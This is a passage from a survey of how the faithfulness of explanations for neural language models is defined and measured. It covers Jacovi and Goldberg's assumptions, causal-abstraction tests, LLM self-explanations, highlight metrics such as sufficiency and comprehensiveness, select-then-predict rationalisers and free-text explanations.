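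Such pairs can be used to test faithfulness metrics. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful explanation in a pair higher. A metric that chose at random would score 0.5. A high score on edited models doesn't guarantee that the metric works on others, and an editor may know which fact changed without knowing how the model uses it. Still, people can supply correct explanations in some cases. The advice against ratings still holds, because the standard in these experiments comes from how someone made the network, not from anyone's impression of the explanation.

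The argument still allows some experiments with people. In forward simulation, a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the network's output. Jacovi and Goldberg include this among the existing tests of faithfulness. Researchers can check the prediction against the actual output, without asking the person whether the explanation seems good.

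Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to networks that their designers call inherently interpretable. They treat inherent interpretability as a claim to be tested, and point out that researchers once made the same claim about attention weights.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness in the literature. Researchers instead wrote their own tests of properties they thought a good explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests but do not defend the assumptions.

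The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The assumption also justifies judging explanations that are themselves models, such as decision trees, by their fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the explanation gives the same output as the network. The copy from the previous section would have perfect fidelity.

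Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks for which the model assumption fails. They trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic by which 8 + 6 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the trained networks represent the numbers as points around a circle. Some of them, the "clocks", add the angles of the two points and read off the result. Others, the "pizzas", take the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. In idealised form, the scores that the two kinds of network give to a candidate answer *c* for the inputs *a* and *b* are

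clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *w* is 2π/59 times a whole number. The extra factor in the second formula becomes small when *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The pizza networks largely overcome this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

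Both kinds of network can reach perfect accuracy, so they can give the same answers by different computations. A method that correctly described one as adding angles and the other as averaging points would fail the test by counterexample. One could defend the assumption by counting the scores as part of the prediction, since the two formulas give different scores. But that would leave almost no pairs to test, because separately trained networks hardly ever produce identical scores.

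The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. To test an explanation method on this basis, researchers change the input slightly and check that the output stays the same. If the explanation changes a lot, that counts against the method. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests are hard to apply to language, because one can't change a word by a tiny amount the way one can change a pixel's brightness.

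The shortcut network shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose it compares the two sentences properly whenever "sleeping" is absent. If someone changes "sleeping" to "napping", the output will still be "contradiction", but for a different reason. A faithful explanation has to change, and the test will count that as a fault. In an attack on attribution methods, Sinha and colleagues changed fewer than 10% of the words on average, which left the predictions intact but reduced the correlation between the rankings of important words by over 20%. They concluded that the attribution methods were fragile. Ju and colleagues object to attacks like this because the reasoning may have changed too, and an unchanged label is weak evidence that it didn't. Even random guessing between two labels gives the same one half of the time.

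The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently. If this holds, a heat map can be faithful, and one can test it by deleting words from the input. Deleting the highest-scoring words should change the output, while deleting the lowest-scoring ones should not. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for highlights formalise this idea.

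Words often don't contribute independently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network adds 2 to the score for contradiction only if "track" and "yard" both appear. Deleting either word lowers the score by 2, and so does deleting both. If the words contributed independently, deleting both would lower it by 4, so no pair of numbers, one for each word, correctly describes all three deletions.

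The results of erasure also depend on what replaces the deleted words. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a network that classifies film reviews, by altering the 20% of words that each method ranked highest and measuring the average drop in the probability of the predicted label. When they deleted the words, a method that itself works by deletion did best (0.541, against 0.477 and 0.466). When they substituted other likely words, the method that itself uses substitutes did best (0.391, against 0.378 and 0.324). The remaining method did best on a third measure, which they designed to suit it. They conclude that the test measures how similar two attribution methods are. *AttributionLab* adds that altering an unimportant part of the input may still change the output a lot, because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data.

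### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers mostly use the three assumptions to show that a method is unfaithful. They expect this to continue indefinitely and consider it unproductive. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so by definition it loses information. By the pigeonhole principle, the explanation and the reasoning must therefore diverge on some inputs.

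The race-dog pair has 20 words, which allow 2²⁰ highlights, or about a million. The 16,384 numbers in InferSent's joined list would allow 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ combinations even if each number had only two possible values. There are far more combinations than highlights, so by the pigeonhole principle, many different computations must share the same highlight.

But this shows only that a highlight can't identify the computation, not necessarily that it is false. "The output depended on 'track' and 'yard'" can be true of a million different networks. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), a mathematical treatment of causal models at different levels of detail, examines how far a model can leave out detail without becoming inaccurate, and says that coarser models generally lose some accuracy too. I think this is better support for Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion, along with the many counterexamples they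 cite. Most explanations of complicated networks probably can't be strictly faithful, but that is because of the networks and not because of what an explanation is.

Their remedy is to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. They suggest grading faithfulness either by model and task or by region of the input space. A method might be faithful enough for analysing the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. Similarly, its explanations could be trusted for certain inputs even though it fails on others. They challenge other researchers to define these degrees formally.

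### Measuring degrees without defining the process

To judge how accurately an explanation describes a model's reasoning process, we need to know what that process is. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a reasoning process is and how one could compare two of them, but they don't answer these questions.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) takes up their call to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and asks the researcher to state a proposed process in advance. Suppose the proposal is that a network that adds three numbers first adds *a* and *b*, holds the subtotal in a particular group of activations, and then adds *c*. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrites that group with the values it had when the inputs were 4, 5 and 6. If the explanation is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce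 the predicted output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses this score because a perfect match is unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks.

This test requires a candidate explanation and a claim about where the network carries out each step, but nobody has to know the true process beforehand. A low score may mean the candidate is wrong, or only that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Two quite different candidates may both score highly if they describe the network at different levels of detail.

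The clocks and pizzas are such a case. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single algorithm, which combines several partial clues about the answer. They liken this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. The networks' clues are looser than exact remainders, but together they still make one answer stand out. A clock and a pizza therefore use the same reasoning process if that process is described as "combine several partial clues", but not if it is described as "add the angles". The model assumption can't be tested on them until someone chooses a level of description.

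Another approach is to judge explanations against something easier to observe than the process. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, say that earlier frameworks, including Jacovi and Goldberg's, don't specify the practical details well enough. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and score it by the share of the observer's errors it removes. The random heat maps would presumably score badly, since they don't indicate which changes to a review would matter. But a good description of the copy would score perfectly, so the test measures faithfulness to the network's behaviour rather than to its internal steps.

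*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines the faithfulness of attribution scores relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. The second condition avoids testing the model on unfamiliar inputs, but it also means that many existing networks can't be tested by erasure, because their training never included text with missing words.

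So researchers can measure degrees of faithfulness without knowing the reasoning process, but they have to decide which aspect of faithfulness to measure. Different measures may not agree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

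### When a language model explains itself

The assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg listed in 2020 came from work on networks that mostly chose among a few labels. A large language model produces free text and can also explain its own output, which is called a self-explanation. In the July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that self-explanations are highly plausible but questionably faithful, and that all three assumptions fail for the models that write them.

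Herrewijnen and colleagues think researchers measure plausibility too crudely. A layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. People also explain the same decision in different ways, especially for subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech, so similarity to a single human explanation is a poor measure of plausibility. A convincing self-explanation can also do harm. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

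They object to the model assumption because a language model can give different outputs when run twice on the same input, so the same model, presumably using the same process, makes different predictions. This seems to me a reason to repeat the test many times and compare how often each answer occurs, which is close to what they recommend. The randomness can also limit an explanation's score, though Mayne and colleagues found that it accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models they checked. The clocks and pizzas are a more serious problem for the model assumption, because repeating the test wouldn't help.

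The prediction assumption is hard to test on language models because they are sensitive to wording. Removing a comma or adding "Please answer this question" can change a model's output. This doesn't contradict the assumption, since the model's reasoning may have changed too, but it means testers can't rely on their own sense of which inputs are similar.

Herrewijnen and colleagues challenge the linearity assumption by pointing out that a model may ignore the input and rely on knowledge stored in its weights during training. Models sometimes still predict a sentiment after all the words that express one are removed. They acknowledge that this can also be read as a success for the test, because an explanation that cites words that made no difference isn't faithful.

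The test goes wrong if the model uses the input when it is there and falls back on stored knowledge when it isn't. For example, a model might answer "Paris" and cite a sentence in a document stating that Paris is the capital of France. Deleting the sentence would almost certainly leave the answer unchanged, whether or not the model had used it. Changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in the sentence would be more informative, because if the answer also changed to "Lyon", the sentence must be able to influence the output. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that altered text can lead a model to refuse to answer, or can contain patterns that the model exploits.

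Given these objections, researchers need to change the older tests before applying them to language models. Faithfulness may still be measurable, and Herrewijnen and colleagues encourage more work on it.

### Acting on an explanation

Because faithfulness is so hard to establish, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to evaluate actionability as well. An actionable explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. Herrewijnen and colleagues take the idea from *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to research as a whole. Orgad and colleagues consider interpretability research actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability.

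They grade actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from "this could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well experiments show that the action achieves something. They also want comparisons with ordinary alternatives. If a developer can change a model's behaviour just as well by rewording its instructions, a method that requires knowledge of the model's internal parts offers no advantage for that purpose.

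Not everyone accepts this standard. Orgad and colleagues cite Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. They reply that they don't expect every piece of work to be immediately actionable. They also cite Nanda and colleagues, whose "pragmatic" approach focuses on specific problems and uses proxy tasks to make quick progress.

They also argue that a successful application is evidence that an insight reflects how the model really behaves. Whether this holds depends on the action. The random heat maps help users without reflecting anything about the network's reasoning, but these users only decide whether to accept an output, and a green or red light would help them just as much. Suppose instead that a developer changes a group of neurons that, according to an explanation, controls the sentiment of a generated review. The sentiment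 changes while the facts in the review stay the same. That success would be hard to account for if the explanation were false. Orgad and colleagues use this kind of test to measure what they call mechanistic faithfulness, one of their criteria for actionability.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose three uses for self-explanations: putting the results of other explanation methods into plain language for non-experts, supplying arguments to human decision-makers, and giving people a range of perspectives to deliberate about. They argue that actionability complements faithfulness but can't replace it, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

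This is hard to reconcile with their second use. They say that decision-makers should treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. If a model tells a doctor that a test result supports a diagnosis, the doctor can look at the result and judge whether it does, whatever caused the model to say so. Faithfulness matters if the doctor can't check the evidence, or wants to know whether to trust the model with the next patient. So whether it is safe to act on an unfaithful explanation depends on whether the action relies on a claim about the model or only on a claim about the patient.

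Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments but don't run any. For decision support, they would compare people who receive self-explanations with people who don't, measuring their accuracy, speed, workload and how often they wrongly override the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's system of random words and punctuation would do very well in such a comparison, so the comparison can't establish the faithfulness that Herrewijnen and colleagues require for safe action.

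## Highlights

Highlights are the easiest explanations to test by deletion. Researchers can remove either the highlighted words or all the others, and they have based exact definitions of a good highlight on such tests.

### From scores to a mask

A highlight marks the words in an input that are claimed to have been important to the model's decision. For an input *x* of *n* words, it is a list *h* of *n* zeros and ones, where 1 stands for a marked word. Jacovi and Goldberg call this list a binary mask in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up to their paper on faithfulness. They write *h* ⊙ *x* for the text that remains when the mask blanks out the unmarked words.

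Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a 16-word film review, "this film is extraordinarily horrendous and I'm not going to waste any more words ...". Marking "extraordinarily horrendous" gives the mask 0001100000000000, one of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible masks.

A feature attribution instead gives each word a score, and a threshold turns the scores into a mask. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, marks the *k* highest-scoring words, where *k* is the average number that people marked in that dataset. Suppose, with invented scores, that "horrendous" gets 0.90, "extraordinarily" 0.30, "waste" 0.29 and every other word less than 0.10. If *k* is 2, the mask is the one above. It doesn't show that "horrendous" scored three times as high as "extraordinarily", or that "waste" scored only 0.01 less than "extraordinarily". It would also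 leave out a word that pulled strongly towards "positive", because that word would have a large negative score. And because *k* is the same for every text in a dataset, the rule marks two words even when only one affected the prediction.

DeYoung and colleagues also average their results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that the results depend less on a single threshold. This method still uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes.

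One advantage of a mask is that its meaning is fairly clear. Jacovi and Goldberg see only two ways to interpret a heat map, either by reducing it to a highlight or by reading it as a long list of comparisons of which of two parts of the input matters more.

### Compactness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, who call highlights "rationales", require them to be short and sufficient. They want a few words, preferably in unbroken phrases, that lead to nearly the same prediction as the whole text. Wiegreffe and Marasović call the requirement of short, coherent phrases compactness. Lei and colleagues enforce it with a penalty on the mask *z*:

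Ω(*z*) = *λ*₁ Σ *z*ₜ + *λ*₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|.

The first sum counts the marked words, and the second counts the switches between marked and unmarked text. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the weight of each sum. Marking "extraordinarily horrendous" gives two marked words and two switches, while marking "film" and "horrendous" gives the same number of words but four switches.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, add comprehensiveness, which requires that the unmarked text not be enough to predict the label. If *R* is the marked text, *R*ᶜ the rest and *Y* the label, their condition is

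*H*(*Y* | *R*ᶜ) ≥ *H*(*Y* | *R*) + *h*,

where *H* measures uncertainty and *h* is here a margin fixed in advance, not a mask. Someone who sees only the leftover words must be clearly less sure of the label than someone who sees only the highlight.

DeYoung and colleagues turned the two ideas into scores for a single prediction. Let *m*(*x*)ⱼ be the probability that the network gives to its predicted label *j* for the text *x*, and let *r* be the marked words. Then

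sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r*)ⱼ,

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* ∖ *r*)ⱼ,

where *x* ∖ *r* is the text without the marked words. A good highlight has a low sufficiency score, because little probability is lost when only the highlight remains. It has a high comprehensiveness score, because much is lost when the highlight is gone.

The table applies both formulas to the film review, using illustrative probabilities. The network gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 for the full review and 0.50 for an empty text.

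| Highlight | Probability from the highlight alone | Probability from the rest alone | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "extraordinarily horrendous" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| the same, plus "waste any more words on it" | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| "this film is" | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| the whole review | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

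The highlight "extraordinarily horrendous" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because it leaves out the reviewer's remark about not wasting more words on the film, which is probably also a sign of dislike. Adding that remark makes the highlight comprehensive. The definition also needs to include compactness, because otherwise the whole review would score best.

These formulas are about the network's own output, whereas Yu and colleagues' condition is about the correct label. So if the network wrongly called this review positive, a highlight with a good ERASER score would have to support "positive".

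### Is comprehensiveness required?

Wiegreffe and Marasović hold that a valid highlight must be sufficient but need not be comprehensive. They require sufficiency because marked words that don't reasonably indicate the label fail to explain it. Comprehensiveness is different. If a review contains "great" twice, marking one of them is enough to justify the label "positive", but the highlight may not be faithful, because the network may have used the other "great". Marking both avoids this problem, so they regard comprehensiveness as a means of measuring faithfulness, not as part of what makes a highlight valid.

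This seems right when a highlight is meant to explain why a label is correct, since a good reason is still good when there is another. It is less convincing when the highlight is meant to explain the network's output, because leaving out a word the network relied on can give a false picture of the network, even if the marked words would have been enough by themselves.

The choice also affects measurements of plausibility, which usually compare a network's highlights with human ones. Suppose a person marked only "extraordinarily horrendous" and a network's highlight also includes "waste any more words on it". Only two of the network's eight marked words match, a precision of 25%, although the other six aren't wrong. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore advise against comparing comprehensive highlights with human highlights that aren't comprehensive. It is often unclear which human highlights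 are comprehensive. DeYoung and colleagues list those in e-SNLI as more or less comprehensive, but Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree because the instructions required workers to mark only one piece of evidence for a contradiction or neutral explanation.

### Human highlights under the same tests

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tests whether people's highlights, if taken as the standard for plausibility, also score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It uses six datasets and four kinds of model, the most accurate of which was RoBERTa, a large network pre-trained on general text. The paper subtracts the sufficiency difference from 1, so a high score is good on both measures.

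Human highlights often failed. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler and generally less accurate. Their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and far lower for the simpler models, which suggests that the simpler models' probabilities don't change much whichever words one deletes. If so, the better sufficiency scores for those models are only weak evidence that the highlights are good explanations.

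Some highlights scored poorly because the annotator left out relevant words. For the claim that *No Way Out* was released in 1997, the annotator omitted the album's title, and the highlight's sufficiency was 0.005. A Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but the annotator marked only one. That highlight had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the network could still make the same prediction from the other insult.

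In other cases the highlight was fine. For a premise in which a man sits on a couch and a hypothesis in which he is lying on it, the annotator marked the two verbs, "sits" and "laying". Most readers would see the contradiction from those two words, but the sufficiency for RoBERTa was 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute the low score to the network's failure to learn the rule that connects the two verbs.

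Another cause of misleading scores is the label that a network favours when it has nothing to go on. To correct for this, Carton and colleagues compare each highlight with an empty one. Applied to the invented film review, their sufficiency for "this film is" would be 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, which looks moderately good. But an empty highlight would score 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The normalised score is

(0.54 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.04,

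so the three words are almost worthless.

Unfamiliar input can distort these scores too. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on highlighted text alone, its accuracy on such text improved in four of the six datasets, significantly on e-SNLI. In four datasets, it was more accurate with highlights than with full texts, either with this training or without it. So a highlight that fails the sufficiency test for one network may still contain everything a differently trained network needs.

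### What a highlight cannot show

Some human highlights fail because no highlight could explain the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a neutral pair whose premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts and whose hypothesis describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. A worker marked "man" and "running on the sidewalk" in the hypothesis, and the e-SNLI rules did not allow marks in the premise of a neutral pair. But the label is neutral because the premise doesn't mention running. If the premise had described a man jogging on the sidewalk, the same marked words would have been part of an entailment pair. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that only a free-text explanation can justify a neutral label.

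In one of Carton and colleagues' datasets, annotators marked the personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, so harmless comments had empty highlights. Because RoBERTa favours "no attack" even for an empty text, one of these highlights received a high sufficiency score of 0.971. After normalisation, an empty highlight scores 0 by definition.

A short selection of words can't show that something is absent, because an absence concerns the whole text. If every word of a harmless comment or a neutral pair were marked, a reader could check that nothing is there. That highlight would be sufficient, but it would not be compact and would be no more useful than the text itself.

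A mask also can't show whether a network needs all the marked words or whether any one of them is enough. Suppose one network outputs "contradiction" only when the input contains both "track" and "yard", and another outputs "positive" when a review contains "great" at least once. If the review contains "great" twice, marking both words gives good sufficiency and comprehensiveness in each case, even though the second network needs only one of them.

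Carton and colleagues can still reveal this by removing words from a highlight at random and measuring how fast each score falls. Unmarking one "great" leaves the highlight sufficient, but comprehensiveness drops sharply because a "great" is now among the unmarked words. Sufficiency drops sharply if "track" is unmarked, while comprehensiveness stays high. The human highlights of film reviews and Wikipedia attacks behaved mostly like "great", and those of e-SNLI mostly like "track" and "yard".

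A highlight also can't include anything from outside the text, such as the knowledge of the world and causal mechanisms that Hartmann and Sonntag mention. Their point is close to Tan's objection that evidence alone doesn't explain. Given these limits, Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that researchers check whether highlighting can explain a label before they ask anyone to do it.

### Networks that select before they predict

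So far the highlight has come from a person or from an analysis of a finished network. Lei and colleagues instead built the highlight into the network, so that it has to select words before it can predict anything. Their main example is predicting the star ratings that people gave to beers. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the design has two parts, which work as follows:

1. The selector reads the whole review and computes, for each word, a probability of marking it.
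2. It draws a mask from these probabilities.
3. The predictor receives only the marked words and predicts the ratings.

The two parts learn together. The loss for each mask is the squared error of the prediction plus the penalty Ω for length and breaks. Ideally, training would minimise the average loss over all possible masks, but a review averages about 145 words, which allows about 2¹⁴⁵ masks. Training therefore samples a few masks per review and makes those with lower loss more probable.

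This works without highlights marked by people. In one review that gave five stars for appearance, the selector highlighted "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" for that rating. On about a thousand reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by topic, 96.3% of the words the selector chose for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a method based on attention weights.

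In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) point out that drawing masks at random can make training unstable. Their version, FRESH, uses importance scores from one network to choose the highlights, then trains a separate predictor on the highlighted text alone.

"Faithful by construction" refers to the third step. The predictor never receives the unmarked words, so they can't have influenced what it did with the marked ones. DeYoung and colleagues considered such highlights "inherently faithful" and didn't compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for them, only their agreement with human highlights. They noted in a footnote that this assumes the two parts are independent.

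### How the mask can carry the answer

Yu and colleagues had already described a way this design can fail, which they call degeneration. If the selector can determine the label by itself, it could mark only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor could then get every label right based on whether it received a first or last word. The one-word highlight would be fully sufficient for predicting the label but would not explain why the text got that label.

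Their remedy is to add a third part, which tries to predict the label from the unmarked words. Training rewards the selector when this part fails. That rules out the first-and-last-word code, which would leave all the informative words for the third part to use. They prove that a selector that meets all three criteria is the best possible solution to their training problem. But the criteria concern what information the highlight contains, not which part of it the predictor uses. A selector could mark every informative word, plus a comma whenever the label is negative, and still meet all three criteria, even though the predictor might look only at the comma.

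Degeneration is still a research topic. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) cites a 2022 argument that some earlier fixes are not guaranteed to prevent it. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) finds it more severe when the two parts are pre-trained language models. One possible cause is correlation in the data. People who like how a beer looks tend to like its smell, so a selector can select comments about smell to predict the appearance rating.

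Jacovi and Goldberg generalise degeneration to what they call Trojan explanations, in which the highlight carries information in a way the user wouldn't expect. The information may be in the positions of the marks, the number of commas or the absence of any marks. They tested whether this was possible in practice by training a separate network to predict a select-then-predict model's decisions from the mask alone, without any words.

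| Source of the masks | IMDB film reviews (chance 50%) | AG News topics (chance 25%) | Evidence Inference (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' model | 69.1% | 41.4% | 33.5% |
| FRESH | 54.2% | 35.4% | 38.9% |

The masks from Lei and colleagues' model clearly contained information about its decisions on IMDB, but almost none on Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical trial reports. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the predictor could have used this information, but that the result doesn't prove it did.

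That modest conclusion still needs care, because honest highlights can also reveal the label. In the Wikipedia data, people marked about 35% of the words in comments with an attack and less than 5% in comments without one. Anyone could guess the label from those masks, although the annotators weren't signalling to each other. A mask also shows the text's length, which may itself be informative. So a Trojan explanation should make the label predictable from the mask at above-chance accuracy, but that accuracy is not good evidence of a Trojan explanation. A better test would keep the mask and replace the marked words with others of the opposite meaning. A predictor that relied on the words should then change its answer, while one that used only the mask could not.

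### A selector that decides covertly

Jacovi and Goldberg's other main counterexample, which does not need a code, is an imagined review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned from the training data that "Iran" goes with negative reviews. It has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. So it decides on "negative" because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed".

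Suppose that only 60% of the reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, because people also write "not disappointed". If the selector marks the word only after classifying the review as negative from other evidence, and 90% of those classifications are correct, then 90% of the reviews in which the predictor receives "disappointed" are negative. The predictor therefore learns to treat the word as a strong sign of a negative review because of the selector's hidden classification.

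To the user, the network seems to have given too much weight to "disappointed". But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the output to "positive", so the output depended on a word outside the highlight. This is the clearest objection to "faithful by construction". The construction guarantees only that the predictor never received "Iran", which could still have affected the output through the selector, because the selector read everything. The highlight is therefore faithful to the predictor but not to the network as a whole. Yu and colleagues' third part would help here, since it could use an unmarked "Iran" and so push the selector to mark it.

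Jacovi and Goldberg see a problem in the purpose that users attribute to a highlight. Users may take it as a summary, chosen without an answer in mind, from which the predictor then draws a conclusion. Or they may take it as evidence chosen afterwards to support a decision. A selector trained on the final task can guarantee neither, because it may make the decision itself and then choose a highlight that leads the predictor to the same decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation "human-aligned" if the system behaves as its users assume.

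They also object that selecting part of the text first usually makes a network less accurate. People can mark their reasons without getting worse at the task, but on IMDB, Lei and colleagues' design made 22% more errors than a comparable network that read the full text, and FRESH made 15% more.

### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to reverse the order:

1. The predictor reads the whole text and outputs a label.
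2. The selector chooses a highlight.
3. The system runs the predictor on the highlight alone and accepts the highlight only if the label is the same.

The output already exists, so the selector can no longer influence it, and no accuracy is lost. The highlight is presented only as evidence that supports the decision, and the last step checks that it does. Because the predictor has to handle fragments, its training also includes randomly highlighted texts.

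However, the check is weak. In the invented film review, "this film is" alone gives "negative" a probability of 0.52. The check requires only that "negative" remain the more probable label, so these three words pass despite their poor sufficiency score of 0.46. The whole review always passes too. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that many highlights will pass and that some will be trivial, such as the single word "nice" in a long, mixed review of a book holder.

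The film about Iran is a harder case if the predictor now reads the whole review and outputs "negative" because of "Iran". The selector highlights "disappointed", which is enough to produce "negative" by itself, so the highlight passes a sufficiency test. This involves no false claim, because the highlight is presented only as support for the output, not as a complete account of it. But a user would be just as likely as before to miss the influence of "Iran". A comprehensiveness test would reveal the omission, since the output would stay negative after "disappointed" was deleted. This is a reason to want comprehensive explanations of a network's output, beyond their being easier to measure.

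Jacovi and Goldberg use contrast to choose among the highlights that pass. The user names a foil, which is an alternative to the original output, and marks words that seem to support it. If the predictor outputs the foil from these words alone, the system searches for the smallest addition that restores the original output. In their automatic version, the system also chooses the starting words. In one example, a news article about a flaw in Siemens phones belonged under "Business", but the network labelled it "Sci/Tech". The body of the article alone gave "Business". Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the label to "Sci/Tech", so a developer would know to check how the network treats those words.

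This could also help with the film about Iran. Adding either "Iran" or "disappointed" to "interesting movie", which presumably gives "positive", might change the label to "negative". The user will see "Iran" if the system reports every smallest addition, as in the Siemens example, but may see just "disappointed" if it reports only one.

### Highlights for large language models

Highlights for a large language model are often meant to show which part of a supplied document it used, if any. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) creates cases where this is known. Some use a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, like the altered sentence about Lyon in the previous section. If the model gives the passage's answer, a good highlight should mark that answer in the passage. Other cases include an irrelevant passage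 with a distracting wrong answer.

This avoids using human highlights as the standard for faithfulness. But it covers only answers that appear word for word in the text, so it can't show whether a highlight also identifies the other words that influenced the model.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes this framework and also introduces MechLight, a method that builds a highlight from the activity of particular attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one word to another. MechLight did better than the other methods in most tests across five models and four datasets.

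One can also ask a language model which words mattered. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which feature attributions were more faithful than such self-explanations. Training may narrow the gap. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to explain an answer with one word, by listing it, blanking it out or changing it. A larger share of their explanations then passed a faithfulness test, even when there was no limit on the number of words. However, only the models that listed words improved consistently across explanation lengths.

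*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit a text so that their own decision changes. Larger models succeeded more often, and the words they edited were closer to the words that people mark. Prompting the models to base the edit on a highlight made the edits smaller and more like human highlights, but the edits changed the model's decision less often. Judging the edits by their resemblance to human highlights would therefore have favored the less faithful ones.

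Edits can also show some things that a highlight cannot. In the example of the man in white shorts, no highlight can show why the label is neutral, because the premise is missing information. Adding "runs on the sidewalk" to the premise changes the label to entailment, which shows what was missing.

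## Free-text explanations

The writer of a free-text explanation can use any words, including ones that are not in the input, which removes several limits of highlights. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The label is neutral because the premise doesn't establish that the two are related. A highlight can't show this, but a crowd worker explained it in one sentence: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." In another pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The worker supplied a fact that neither sentence contains, namely that holding a stick takes hands.

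A sentence can also describe how parts of an input work together. It can distinguish a case where either occurrence of "great" would have been enough from one where the network requires both "track" and "yard", while a highlight would mark two words in each case. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that free text need not be in the same medium as the input, so it can explain the label of a photograph or the steering of a self-driving car.

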